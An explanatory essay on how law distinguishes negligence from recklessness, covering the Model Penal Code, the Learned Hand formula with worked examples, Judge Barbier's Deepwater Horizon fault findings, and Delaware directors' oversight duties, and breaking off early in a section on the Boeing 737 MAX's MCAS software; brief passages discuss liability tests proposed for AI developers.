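# Risk-taking and recklessness in frontier technology companies, and how governance can tell them apart

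## What the law means by negligence and recklessness

Companies that drill in deep water, fly new aircraft, launch rockets, put self-driving cars on public roads or build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models cannot avoid exposing some people to danger. In law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. Negligence is the less serious fault of failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not they noticed the danger. Courts need to distinguish the two because penalties rise with fault. Boards, regulators and newspapers also use both words to judge companies, usually more loosely.

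Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise die within days and has no safer treatment, knowing that nine in ten such patients die during surgery. A second surgeon performs the same operation on a patient whom a slow course of drugs would probably have saved, because surgery will free the bed by the weekend. Almost everyone would call only the second surgeon reckless, even though the chance of death is nine in ten in both cases.

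The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes a 1955 passage by the lawyers who drafted the best-known American definition of recklessness. They wrote that a surgeon may knowingly perform an operation that is "very likely to be fatal" without being reckless, so long as he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. So the probability of harm cannot be the whole test, and most of the argument is about the rest of it.

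### Degrees of fault

Knowledge is the next level of fault above recklessness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes drafted by the American Law Institute (a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars), a person knowingly causes a result when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. That definition needs care when a company acts on a large scale. A car maker, for example, is practically certain that some of its customers will die in its cars. The Institute's commentary on civil law does not treat this kind of statistical certainty as an intention to harm. This is sensible, because otherwise every maker of cars, ladders or medicines would be an intentional wrongdoer.

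Gross negligence falls between negligence and recklessness, and is the least settled of these terms. It means an extreme departure from reasonable care, but some courts also require awareness of the danger, which makes it nearly a synonym for recklessness. Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, found authorities on both sides. An English judge complained in 1843 that gross negligence was just negligence with "a vituperative epithet" added. Readers of a judgment that uses the term need to check which meaning the court intended.

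### The Model Penal Code test

The Code is not itself law, but several legislatures have enacted its wording. The *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* on Justia repeat its definition of recklessness almost word for word. The Code's definition, in Section 2.02(2)(c), has four parts, and a prosecutor must prove all of them.

The first is awareness. The person must "consciously" disregard the risk, so a manager who never noticed it is at most negligent. However, when a crime requires knowledge of a fact, section 2.02(7) says it is enough that the person is aware of a high probability that the fact exists, unless they actually believe it does not. This covers much of what lawyers call wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one suspects to be true.

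The risk must also be substantial. The Code gives no figure but refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone may well be substantial even though the same chance of scratching a car is not.

The risk must also be unjustifiable, which the jury decides by weighing the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances as the person knew them. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that awareness is subjective, a fact about the defendant's mind, while justification is objective, a matter of what a reasonable person would do. Sincerely believing that a known risk is worth taking therefore does not protect a founder, though sincerely believing there is no danger may protect them a great deal, at least in criminal law. This difference causes trouble whenever a confident person runs a dangerous enterprise.

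Finally, disregarding the risk must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. The jury decides this by judging the conduct as a whole. The drafters admitted that they could not define the test more precisely, and that any wording of it would ultimately beg the question.

Criminal negligence under the Code differs from recklessness mainly in that the person only "should be aware" of the danger. The risk must still be substantial and unjustifiable and the lapse gross, so criminal negligence is a more serious fault than the ordinary negligence of civil lawsuits. Hawaii's legislators saw this gap when they adopted their version of the Code, and added a separate category of "simple negligence", essentially the civil standard, for one homicide offence.

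Robinson's more basic criticism, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, is that these definitions help a court decide whether a person deserves blame for disregarding a risk but do not tell anyone beforehand which risks the law prohibits. That may be tolerable for a driver, but a company planning a hazardous test may not get the clearest statement of the rule until the verdict. This is one reason some regulators set numerical limits on public risk in advance.

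### Awareness in England and in civil law

From the early 1980s, English courts could convict a defendant of reckless damage if the risk was obvious to an ordinary person, even if the defendant had given it no thought. This changed with *R v G*, in which two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers in the yard behind a shop and left them burning. The boys expected the fire to burn itself out, but it spread to the building and did about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, allowed their appeal on 16 October 2003. The High Court of Australia later summarised the decision as making foresight of the consequences an essential ingredient of recklessness.

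The test now in use appears in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage* guidance. A person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances known to them. The risk need not be "substantial", so an English court can find someone reckless for running a small risk without good reason. Whether taking a known risk was reckless therefore depends on whether it was unreasonable. Australian federal law requires awareness of a "substantial" risk, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* sets out. In England, someone who fails to notice a risk can still be criminally liable. *R v G* interpreted a statute on damage to property, and a person who kills through gross negligence can be guilty of manslaughter if the risk of death would have been obvious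 to a reasonably prudent person.

In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about prison officials who fail to protect inmates, the U.S. Supreme Court explained how American criminal and civil law differ on recklessness. Criminal law generally requires that the defendant knew of the risk, while civil law generally also covers a risk "so obvious that it should be known". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of civil liability for accidents, follows the civil approach. Under section 2, which Rapp quotes from the final draft of 2005, a person is reckless if he or she either knows of the risk or is aware of facts from which anyone else in the same position would plainly see it, and if the burden of taking precautions is so slight, relative to the danger, that failing to take them demonstrates indifference.

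The tests can give different results for an executive who receives three reports of cracked seals and never asks what a cracked seal might do. Under the Code or *R v G*, a jury has to find that the executive actually saw the danger, though it may infer this from the reports. The Restatement requires only that the reports would have made the danger obvious to someone else in the same job. If the reports never reached the executive because nobody had set up a system for sending them, a negligence claim can still succeed, since a reasonable company would have had such a system.

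Rapp doubts that any of these formulas has much effect on how courts decide. He read the American decisions and concluded that courts mostly apply moral intuition and cite a definition afterwards. He also argues, from behavioural economics and neuroscience, that people do not sort their decisions cleanly into conscious and unconscious ones; they are over-optimistic and they deceive themselves. He would prefer to stop defining recklessness and describe only its consequences, such as exposure to punitive damages (money awarded beyond the victim's loss, to punish and deter). His criticism is more persuasive than his proposal, because a company deciding whether to go ahead with a test needs some idea of what a jury will look for, and a list of penalties does not provide it.

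### The Learned Hand formula

All these tests require a way to decide when a precaution was due. The best-known one comes from a case about a barge that sank. On 4 January 1944, a tug crew in New York Harbor badly adjusted the lines of a row of barges, and six of them drifted off. One, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge below the waterline, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later.

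Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving her unattended. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) he reasoned that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for omitting a precaution when

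B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that P rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that B is real too, because a bargee must sometimes go ashore and the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held that it was fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose a company wants to test-fire a new rocket engine beside a public road. Its engineers put the chance that the engine bursts and kills a passing motorist at 1 in 1,000, and they value that loss, crudely, at $20 million. The expected loss, P × L, is then $20,000. Closing the road for an hour would cost $2,000 and cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, reducing the expected loss to $200. Due care requires the closure because the company would spend $2,000 to avoid $19,800 of expected harm.

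A $300,000 blast wall would remove the remaining $200 of expected harm per firing. The company need not build it for a single firing. If it closes the road, fires once without a wall, and a fragment kills a motorist on a more distant road, the company has been unlucky but, by this formula, not negligent. Repetition can make the same risk unacceptable. If the company plans 2,000 firings on the same spot, the remaining expected harm adds up to $400,000, which is more than the price of the wall, so the company would have to build the wall as well as close the road.

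With P, L and B unchanged, leaving the road open could be negligent or reckless, depending on what people at the company know. If nobody does the calculation, the company is negligent, because a reasonable company would have done it. If the site manager has the figures and understands them, but leaves the road open because arranging a closure is a nuisance, the manager has consciously disregarded the risk. The closure would have cost a tenth of the harm it would have avoided, which is good evidence of indifference, so a jury could find the manager's decision reckless.

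Recklessness requires both awareness of the danger and a wide gap between the burden and the danger. Had the closure cost $19,000, refusing it would still have failed Hand's test by $800, and the manager would still have known of the danger, but few people would call so close a decision a gross deviation. Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained*, which sets out California's jury instruction, also quotes a 2016 decision in which a state appeal court described this combination. The court held that a jury may regard knowingly breaking staffing rules to cut costs, and so endangering elderly patients, as "qualitatively different" from simple negligence.

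This favours the company that never calculates to some extent, at least in criminal law, but less than one might fear. Failing to investigate is negligent where a reasonable company would have looked, and the Restatement's alternative test of obvious facts covers people who had the evidence but drew no conclusion. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, adds that ignorance is a weaker excuse when a company could have found the fact with a quick database search than when finding it would have taken archivists months. Calculation can also protect a company, because one that worked out the figures for the wall and declined to build it for a single test has a record of taking the danger seriously.

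### Why the size of the risk does not settle the matter

A surgeon who operates on a dying patient with a 90 per cent risk of killing them is not reckless, but a site manager who runs a 0.1 per cent risk may be. The difference lies in what the risk was for and whether it was avoidable.

Scholars dispute whether creating a very small risk can be reckless. Rapp objects that, under the Restatement's wording, a person who creates a tiny risk could be reckless merely because avoiding it would have been almost no burden. He argues that such conduct may be wasteful but lacks the moral wrong that people associate with recklessness. The tort scholars Henderson and Twerski, whom he cites, would require the risk to reach some minimum level. Their threshold seems reasonable for trivial harms, but it is harder to defend when the possible harm is a disaster, because a very small chance of killing thousands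 of people may matter more than a large chance of a broken arm.

Whether a risk is justified depends on the purpose of the conduct, so its benefits count, including benefits to other people. An ambulance driver who speeds through a red light to help a patient may endanger strangers as much as a teenager who does it for a thrill, but the driver's purpose can justify the risk. If only the actor's own gain counted, a vaccine trial or the launch of a lifeboat would be hard to justify. In Hand's formula, these benefits are part of B, the burden of taking a precaution. When the precaution is to abandon the activity, B includes everything that other people would lose.

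But a benefit justifies only the danger necessary to obtain it. The value of a new engine may justify firing it, but not firing it beside open traffic, since the company could have closed the road and still developed the engine. Companies often respond to a complaint about one omitted precaution by defending the whole enterprise.

The formula gives equal weight to a dollar that the company saves and a dollar that a stranger loses, but a jury that considers the purpose of the conduct can weigh them differently. The second surgeon's conduct is offensive partly because the patient bore the risk while the hospital got the bed.

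### When nobody knows the probability

The formula's main weakness is that it requires a value for P, the probability of harm, and there may be no reliable estimate of P for a new technology. Hand could draw on more than a century of court decisions about unattended vessels. When a machine is the first of its kind, someone has to estimate P by judgement, and the people best placed to do so often want the project to go ahead.

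Uncertainty about P matters less than it seems when a precaution is cheap. One can rearrange the formula to find how large P must be to justify the precaution. In the engine test, that threshold is roughly $2,000 divided by $20 million, or 1 in 10,000. The engineers need not know whether the true chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000, because the road should close either way. The method fails when both the burden and the possible loss are enormous. If a precaution costs $1 billion and the feared loss is $10 trillion, the threshold is again 1 in 10,000, but two competent experts may differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of P, with no accident record to settle the disagreement.

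*Operational Agency* (2026) applies Hand's formula to AI, with B as the cost of safeguards such as content filters and human oversight. It concedes that estimates of P, the probability of harm, are typically speculative, and proposes that an AI system's internal risk assessments could serve as evidence of it. Those assessments would help to show what a developer had been told, but they could still be wrong, since a system without a history of serious accidents has little to check its predictions against. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that courts judge reasonableness by what specialists know of the potential risk. This is probably the best available substitute for a known accident rate, though it works poorly where the specialists disagree.

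Another question is exactly what a developer or user must foresee. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer cannot predict which particular falsehood a language model will produce, and that a user cannot predict which steps an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself) will take. It accepts that foreseeing trouble in general may establish a duty of care, but argues that this leaves open how to divide the fault among the parties. For a duty to exist in the barge case, it was enough that somebody might well handle the lines carelessly in a hurried harbour. Hand did not require anyone to have foreseen a tanker's propeller.

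Uncertainty also has to count equally for benefits and harms. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict their systems' benefits while their lawyers argue that the harms are impossible to predict. A company that relies on a forecast of great benefits has conceded that forecasting is possible, so it has to explain why it made no comparable effort to forecast the harm.

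Judges and investigators seldom have figures for P, L and B, so they work from facts they can establish. What the company knew, and when, shows whether it was aware of the risk, and a warning that someone read and set aside counts for more than one that was never written. Whether the benefits could justify the risk depends partly on who bore it and whether they understood and accepted it. Comparing the precautions the company took with those it considered and dropped shows how much the burden of precaution differed from the danger. It also matters who could stop the work, because a warning is of little use if it reaches only people without the power to act on it. Two tugs with pumps came to help the drifting barges that afternoon in 1944 and could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but nobody was aboard the barge to tell them it was leaking.

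## Deepwater Horizon: one court ranks three companies by fault

Unlike the *Anna C*, the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* had people aboard who could raise the alarm. On 20 April 2010 those in charge noticed a warning sign, discussed it and explained it away. The rig exploded less than two hours later. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

Judge Carl Barbier tried the main claims in New Orleans without a jury and had to divide the fault among three companies. BP ran the well, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement and a second team to monitor the well data. Barbier held in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014) that BP had been reckless and bore 67 per cent of the fault, while Transocean (30 per cent) and Halliburton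 (3 per cent) had been only negligent.

### A well with almost no margin

The rock around a deep well holds oil and gas under pressure. During drilling, the crew keeps them out by filling the well with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas flow in, which drillers call a kick. An uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. If the mud is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away, which can also start a kick. Federal rules therefore required a safety margin between the weight of the mud and the weight that would crack the rock.

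BP often drilled its Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, with little or no safety margin. In October 2009 it kept drilling with almost none, and its own expert witness later agreed that this broke the rules. After a kick in March 2010, a BP geologist blamed a "we can get away with this" attitude more than a lack of awareness. In early April all the mud pumped into the well escaped through cracks in the rock. BP spent five days on repairs, then drilled another 100 feet to get through the whole reservoir, again with little or no margin. An expert for the US government called this one of the most dangerous things he had seen in 20 years. Barbier agreed that it was dangerous and found that BP did it for profit. The well was then $60 million over budget and 54 days behind schedule, and each extra day cost BP about $1 million.

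BP next had to seal the well with cement so that the rig could leave. First the crew had to switch a valve near the bottom of the steel casing from two-way to one-way flow by pumping mud through it. The manufacturer's specifications called for 500 to 700 pounds per square inch (psi). Debris blocked the valve, and on the ninth attempt, at 3,142 psi, something gave way. A BP engineer on the rig wrote that day that he was "still not sure what we blew yet". BP never verified that the valve had switched. Barbier concluded that it had not, and that the casing had broken below it. Most of the cement went out through the break and left oil-bearing rock unsealed.

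A cement bond log, which uses sound to locate the cement, would have revealed the problem. A contractor's team was on the rig waiting to run one, but BP sent them ashore on the morning of 20 April. BP's decision tree called for a log only if fluid had escaped into the rock during cementing, and none seemed to have escaped. One BP manager estimated that the log would cost about $528,000 and take 10 to 12 hours, so the total cost including the delay would have been roughly $1 million. If a blowout would do $10 billion of harm, the log is worth running under Hand's formula when its chance of preventing one is greater than 1 in 10,000. BP's senior drilling engineer, Mark Hafle, already expected a bad cement job. Barbier found that a prudent operator would have run the log regardless of the decision tree, and that BP skipped it mainly to save time and money.

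### The negative pressure test

Without the log, the only remaining check on the cement was the negative pressure test, which shows whether the seal will hold once the heavy mud is gone. The crew replaces some of the mud with seawater, so that the pressure in the rock exceeds the pressure in the well, then bleeds the well's pressure down to zero and waits. If the seal is sound, the gauge stays at zero and nothing flows out at the top. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas is probably getting in. The experts at the trial agreed that the criteria are simple, and an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

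The crew can take the reading on the drill pipe, which runs down the middle of the well, or on the kill line, a separate pipe leading to the blowout preventer (a stack of valves on the seabed that can shut the well). If the test is set up properly, the two readings should agree.

The test began at 4:55 p.m. When the drill pipe gave odd readings, BP's representative on the rig, Don Vidrine, moved the test to the kill line. The pressure on the drill pipe then climbed to 1,400 psi and stayed there, while the kill line showed zero pressure and no flow for thirty minutes. At 7:55 Vidrine and his BP colleague Bob Kaluza declared the test a success, and Transocean's crew agreed. They attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", an explanation that no witness at the trial had heard used to pass a test. When Kaluza explained the theory in an email five days later, BP's vice-president for drilling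 in the Gulf replied with several hundred question marks.

The kill line showed zero because something had clogged it. Drillers pump a "spacer" fluid between the mud and the seawater to keep them apart. For this, BP had used a thick leftover material meant for plugging cracked rock. BP believed it could dump the material overboard after it had been through the well, but would have to take it ashore as hazardous waste if it was unused. The supplier had suggested the idea, but had also said the material might plug narrow openings. None of the drilling experts at the trial had seen anyone use it this way.

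The crew went back to replacing mud with seawater. At 8:52 Vidrine called Hafle in Houston and mentioned the test. According to BP's notes of a later interview, Hafle told him that a properly set up test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Vidrine said he was satisfied, and Hafle did not pursue the matter, although he could have checked the well data on his own computer. BP estimated that oil and gas began entering the well just as the call started.

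The call ended at 9:02, about 36 minutes before oil and gas passed the blowout preventer. To repeat the test, the crew would first have had to stop the pumps and close a valve in the preventer, and Barbier found that these steps alone would have secured the well. The crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 for an unrelated pollution check, but at 9:14 Vidrine ordered them to restart pumping. They stopped again by 9:31 to investigate another odd reading, but did not try to shut the well until about 9:41, when gas was already rising toward the rig, which exploded at 9:49.

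### Why BP alone was reckless

Barbier reasoned that the law requires more care as the danger increases. He cited Justice Story, who said in 1822 that leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street for a short time is ordinary neglect, but leaving a bag of jewels there is gross negligence. BP's chief executive testified that about 20 of its wells worldwide were in deep water and at most five, including Macondo, counted as higher risk. BP's staff knew about the trouble with the valve and had decided against the log, so they had every reason to take the last remaining test seriously. Repeating it would have cost very little.

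The court used an older version of the Restatement's test, under which knowing the facts can be enough, so Barbier did not have to find that Vidrine knew the rig might explode. Vidrine was aboard, and it is hard to believe he would have kept pumping if he had thought an explosion likely. A prosecutor applying the Model Penal Code would have had to prove more about what he was thinking.

Barbier also gave an alternative ground, which held even if misreading the test was only an ordinary mistake. He found that a series of negligent acts together showed an extreme departure from proper care and a conscious disregard of known risks. BP had drilled the last 100 feet, lowered the casing with the valve open and no filter to keep out debris, failed to verify the valve, skipped the log, used the leftover spacer and misread the test. It had also allowed other work that made the well harder to monitor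 during the final pumping, and had given the crew no schedule of the pressures to expect. Barbier said profit drove the decisions to drill the last 100 feet, skip the log and use the leftover spacer.

It is fair to add these decisions together because each one added a danger or removed a check, which made the next shortcut harder to excuse. But anyone who looks for mistakes after an accident will find plenty, and eight lapses by different people do not show that any one person was aware of the danger. Barbier dealt with part of this problem by rejecting some of the accusations, finding, for example, that BP's engineers had properly debated the casing design. He also relied on emails showing that staff knew they were taking risks. One engineer, discussing a decision to centre the casing with 6 devices when Halliburton's modelling called for 21, wrote "who cares, it's done, end of story, will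 probably be fine". The missing devices turned out not to have caused the blowout, so the email is evidence only of attitude.

Transocean's crew made serious mistakes too. They accepted the test result, missed a later warning and shut the well too late. They sent the gas to a separator that vented onto the rig, when they could have diverted it overboard. Transocean had maintained the preventer so badly that its automatic shut-off failed. Barbier still called this only negligence, partly because BP had contributed to most of the failures and nobody had told the crew what Hafle said. The crew responded to some of the signals and had only minutes to react, whereas BP had had days. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, visible efforts to put safety first had helped both contractors.

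Halliburton's 3 per cent share covers only its failure to spot one pressure anomaly. Barbier called its conduct over the cement egregious, including the destruction of computer simulations after the accident. The cement was unstable, and Halliburton had not disclosed all its test results. But most of the cement had gone to the wrong place, where even good cement would not have sealed the well, so its quality did not cause the blowout. A low percentage can therefore mean that a company's bad conduct did not affect the outcome.

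### A difference of degree and a difference of kind

BP had already pleaded guilty to crimes arising from the accident and admitted that its representatives supervised the test negligently, but it denied anything worse than negligence. Under the federal Clean Water Act, the maximum penalty rises steeply if a spill results from "gross negligence or willful misconduct". BP argued that gross negligence requires awareness of the risk, while the government argued that an extreme departure from proper care is enough.

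Barbier sided with the government. In his view, gross negligence differs from ordinary negligence only in how far someone fell short of proper care, while recklessness also depends on what the person knew, or had reason to know, about the danger. His main argument came from the wording of the law. Congress had treated gross negligence and wilful misconduct separately, and both sides agreed that wilful misconduct included recklessness. If gross negligence also meant recklessness, the two terms would overlap.

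Barbier did not rely on this argument alone. An appeal court had recently left the meaning of gross negligence unclear, so he also applied the stricter standard of recklessness and found that BP's conduct met it. *The BP Spill and the Meaning of 'Gross Negligence or Willful Misconduct'* (2011), a law review article published before the trial, quoted the torts scholars Prosser and Keeton on how hard it is to draw satisfactory lines between degrees of negligence. Because Barbier found that BP's conduct met both standards, its penalty did not depend on where he drew the line for gross negligence.

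### Compliance was not a defence

No federal regulation at the time explicitly required a negative pressure test. That did not excuse BP from reading the test properly, because every party accepted that it was critical to safety. The small volume of cement BP used appears to have met the federal minimum, but Barbier held that using so little gave BP more reason to check where the cement had gone.

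Federal rules also imposed general duties, such as working in a "safe and workmanlike manner" and keeping wells under control at all times, and Barbier found that BP's handling of the test had breached them. Such duties are useful when engineers are trying things that no specific rule covers yet. Their drawback is the one Robinson identified in criminal law, that a company may not learn exactly what they require until after the accident.

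### What the finding cost

Under the Clean Water Act, the owner of a leaking well can owe up to $1,100 a barrel even if it did nothing wrong. The statute set the maximum for gross negligence or wilful misconduct at $3,000, which regulators later raised. BP wanted the $3,000 maximum, but Barbier chose $4,300 in the *Order as to the Maximum CWA Per-Barrel Civil Penalty* (2015), as MarineLink reported. After a separate trial, he had put the spill at 3.19 million barrels. That figure excluded about 810,000 barrels collected during the clean-up, according to Marine Technology News' *US Judge* (2015).

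| Basis for the penalty | Maximum per barrel | Maximum for 3.19 million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, or ordinary negligence | $1,100 | $3.51 billion |
| Gross negligence, on BP's reading | $3,000 | $9.57 billion |
| Gross negligence, as the court ruled | $4,300 | $13.72 billion |

BP settled in 2015, before Barbier had set the penalty. It agreed to pay a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion over many years, as part of a wider settlement worth more than $20 billion. The penalty was about $1,720 a barrel, well below the maximum, but the total was $2 billion more than a court could have imposed for ordinary negligence.

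### Were the employees' faults BP's own?

Barbier thought the employees' conduct deserved punitive damages as well, but he could not award them under the maritime precedent of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Under that precedent, a company generally owes punitive damages only if the misconduct came from corporate policy, or if an official with power to make policy took part in it or approved it. Vidrine and Hafle had no such power, and Barbier found no reckless corporate policy. He nonetheless wrote that BP had entrusted these men with a critical part of a massive operation and should be viewed as the wrongdoer. He added that BP would have been liable for punitive damages under the rules of two other federal circuits.

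The Clean Water Act penalty was different because Congress had removed a similar restriction in 1990, so BP was answerable for its employees whatever their rank. The Fifth Circuit's rule protects shareholders from punishment for a rogue employee's actions. But it also lets a company reduce its risk of punishment by leaving dangerous decisions to people too junior to make policy.

Critics can object, with some merit, that Barbier turned a half-hour misjudgment by two employees into the recklessness of a corporation. Vidrine and Kaluza had spent three hours on the test, and an experienced crew agreed with them. The US Department of Justice (2012) had accused BP of "A Culture of Corporate Recklessness", but Barbier found that BP had a system for preventing major accidents and that nobody had shown it to be defective. BP also argued that Hafle was unsure which set of readings Vidrine meant. Barbier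 replied that Hafle could have asked. This is a convincing criticism of Hafle, though failing to ask one more question on the telephone is not what most people mean by "reckless".

BP's published investigation report said there was no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the odd pressure, although the investigators knew about the call to Hafle. They testified that they left it out because the test was already over. Barbier called the report's statement "patently false" and inferred that they had omitted the call to avoid further blame.

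BP asked Barbier to amend his findings or order a new trial, arguing that he had relied on improper expert testimony about the broken casing. He refused in his *Order as to BP's Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings* (2014), because BP's own lawyer had drawn out the testimony in cross-examination. He added that BP had challenged only the finding based on the series of mistakes, so the finding on the pressure test would have stood anyway. Yet the series is the better answer to the complaint about a half-hour misjudgment, because it covers decisions spread over eleven days. Some of them were made in Houston, where the BP manager John Guide chose to go ahead with the cement after the trouble with the valve and to skip the log.

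## Boeing 737 MAX: what directors must know about safety

Barbier traced the decisions at Macondo to engineers and managers, and BP's directors played almost no part in his findings. But directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest projects and can order a company to stop. When a disaster costs a company money, its shareholders sometimes sue the directors for allowing it, most often in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. They usually lose. Delaware's courts start from the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. In 2021, however, a Delaware judge allowed a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors to go ahead over two crashes of the 737 MAX that had killed 346 people.

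### Why corporate law protects bold decisions

William Allen, then head of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, gave the main economic argument for the business judgment rule in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996). Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they can let each one take risks. A director usually owns only a small share of the company and would get only a small share of the gain from a risky project. If directors had to repay the losses whenever such a project failed, they would turn down good ones.

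Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into each of 100 companies. Each company can choose a safe project that turns the $1,000 into $1,100, or a bold one with an even chance of turning it into $3,000 or nothing. If they all choose the safe project, the investor ends up with $110,000. If they all choose the bold one, and the outcomes are independent, the investor can expect about $150,000 and has a better than 99 per cent chance of beating $110,000. About half the companies will still lose everything, and if courts made their directors pay for those losses, directors would soon stop choosing bold projects.

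But passengers cannot diversify away the risk of dying in a crash the way investors can spread their money across many companies. Allen's argument is therefore a good reason to let directors take risks with shareholders' money, but not with anyone's safety. It also depends on the companies' fortunes being independent. An accident that damaged the whole economy would hurt every company in an investor's portfolio at once.

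In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors grossly negligent for agreeing to sell their company after a two-hour meeting, with almost no information about what it was worth. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies adopt a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. Most large companies have one. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who want money from directors after a safety disaster generally have to prove one or the other.

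### Judging a decision after the outcome

The other standard argument for the rule is that judges see a decision only after it has gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this matters. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. The river normally froze in winter and carried no traffic, so the city had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to stay on. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris began to dam the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent, and the recording gave the students that threshold.

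Twenty-five students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before anything had happened. The other 51 heard it as jurors at a trial, after a barge had lodged under the bridge and the flood had damaged a bakery. The jurors were told to judge the probability from what the city knew when it made its decision. Only 24 per cent of the planners would have hired the operator, but 56.9 per cent of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so. About half the jurors were also warned about hindsight and asked to imagine other ways events might have turned out. This made almost no difference, as 56.0 per cent of the warned jurors found against the city, compared with 57.7 per cent of the others.

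The sample was small, and the students decided alone, without a jury's deliberation or instructions on the burden of proof. They may also have picked a verdict first and then a probability to fit it. The planners who wanted an operator put the chance of a flood at 15.9 per cent on average, and the jurors who blamed the city put it at 17.8 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Still, The Jury Expert describes a similar result from a 1999 study by Hastie and colleagues about a railway accident that spilled toxins. Of the participants who knew about the spill, 67 per cent called the company negligent, while 33 per cent of those judging beforehand would have stopped it from operating.

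Courts should not ignore outcomes altogether. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that an outcome can be evidence about the quality of a decision, and that courts have no consistent way of handling such evidence. Suppose the city's experts had been evenly divided between a yearly flood risk of 2 per cent and one of 16 per cent, for an average of 9 per cent. A flood in the first winter is eight times as likely if the higher figure is right, so after seeing one, the jurors should put the risk at about 14 per cent. They would still be wrong to blame the city for having acted on 9 per cent, unless the flood also suggested that the city had misread the evidence it had.

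Hindsight also affects how doctors and city councils are judged, and they have no business judgment rule, so it cannot be the whole reason directors get special protection. Justifying the rule also requires Allen's argument about spreading risk, which is weakest where a decision endangers lives.

### The duty of oversight

Two months after *Gagliardi*, Allen wrote the opinion that gave the exception its name. Caremark International, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments because its employees had illegally paid doctors who referred patients to it. The directors had not decided to make the payments, so there was no business judgment to protect. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about law-breaking reaches them. But he thought only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable, and he approved a settlement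 in which they paid nothing.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his view in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty of oversight if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Either breach requires that they knew they were not doing their job, which the court regarded as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty. As Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* notes, the charter clause therefore does not protect them. The directors in *Stone* won because, although their bank had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, it had a compliance department that reported to the board.

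Bad faith in this sense differs slightly from recklessness, which requires knowing of a danger. Directors without a reporting system may know of no danger, but they are at fault because they know they have left themselves no way of finding out. This resembles wilful blindness, except that the directors need not suspect any particular fact. Bad faith can therefore include some kinds of ignorance that would protect a person in criminal law.

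Shareholders rarely got such claims past a motion to dismiss until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes did not show that the reports had reached it. The directors pointed out that the company had gone through government inspections and that managers briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

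### The software and the two crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down again by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed it to work only at high speed, and only when two different kinds of sensor agreed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by about 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The new version relied on a single sensor, a small vane that measures the angle of the oncoming air. If the vane wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

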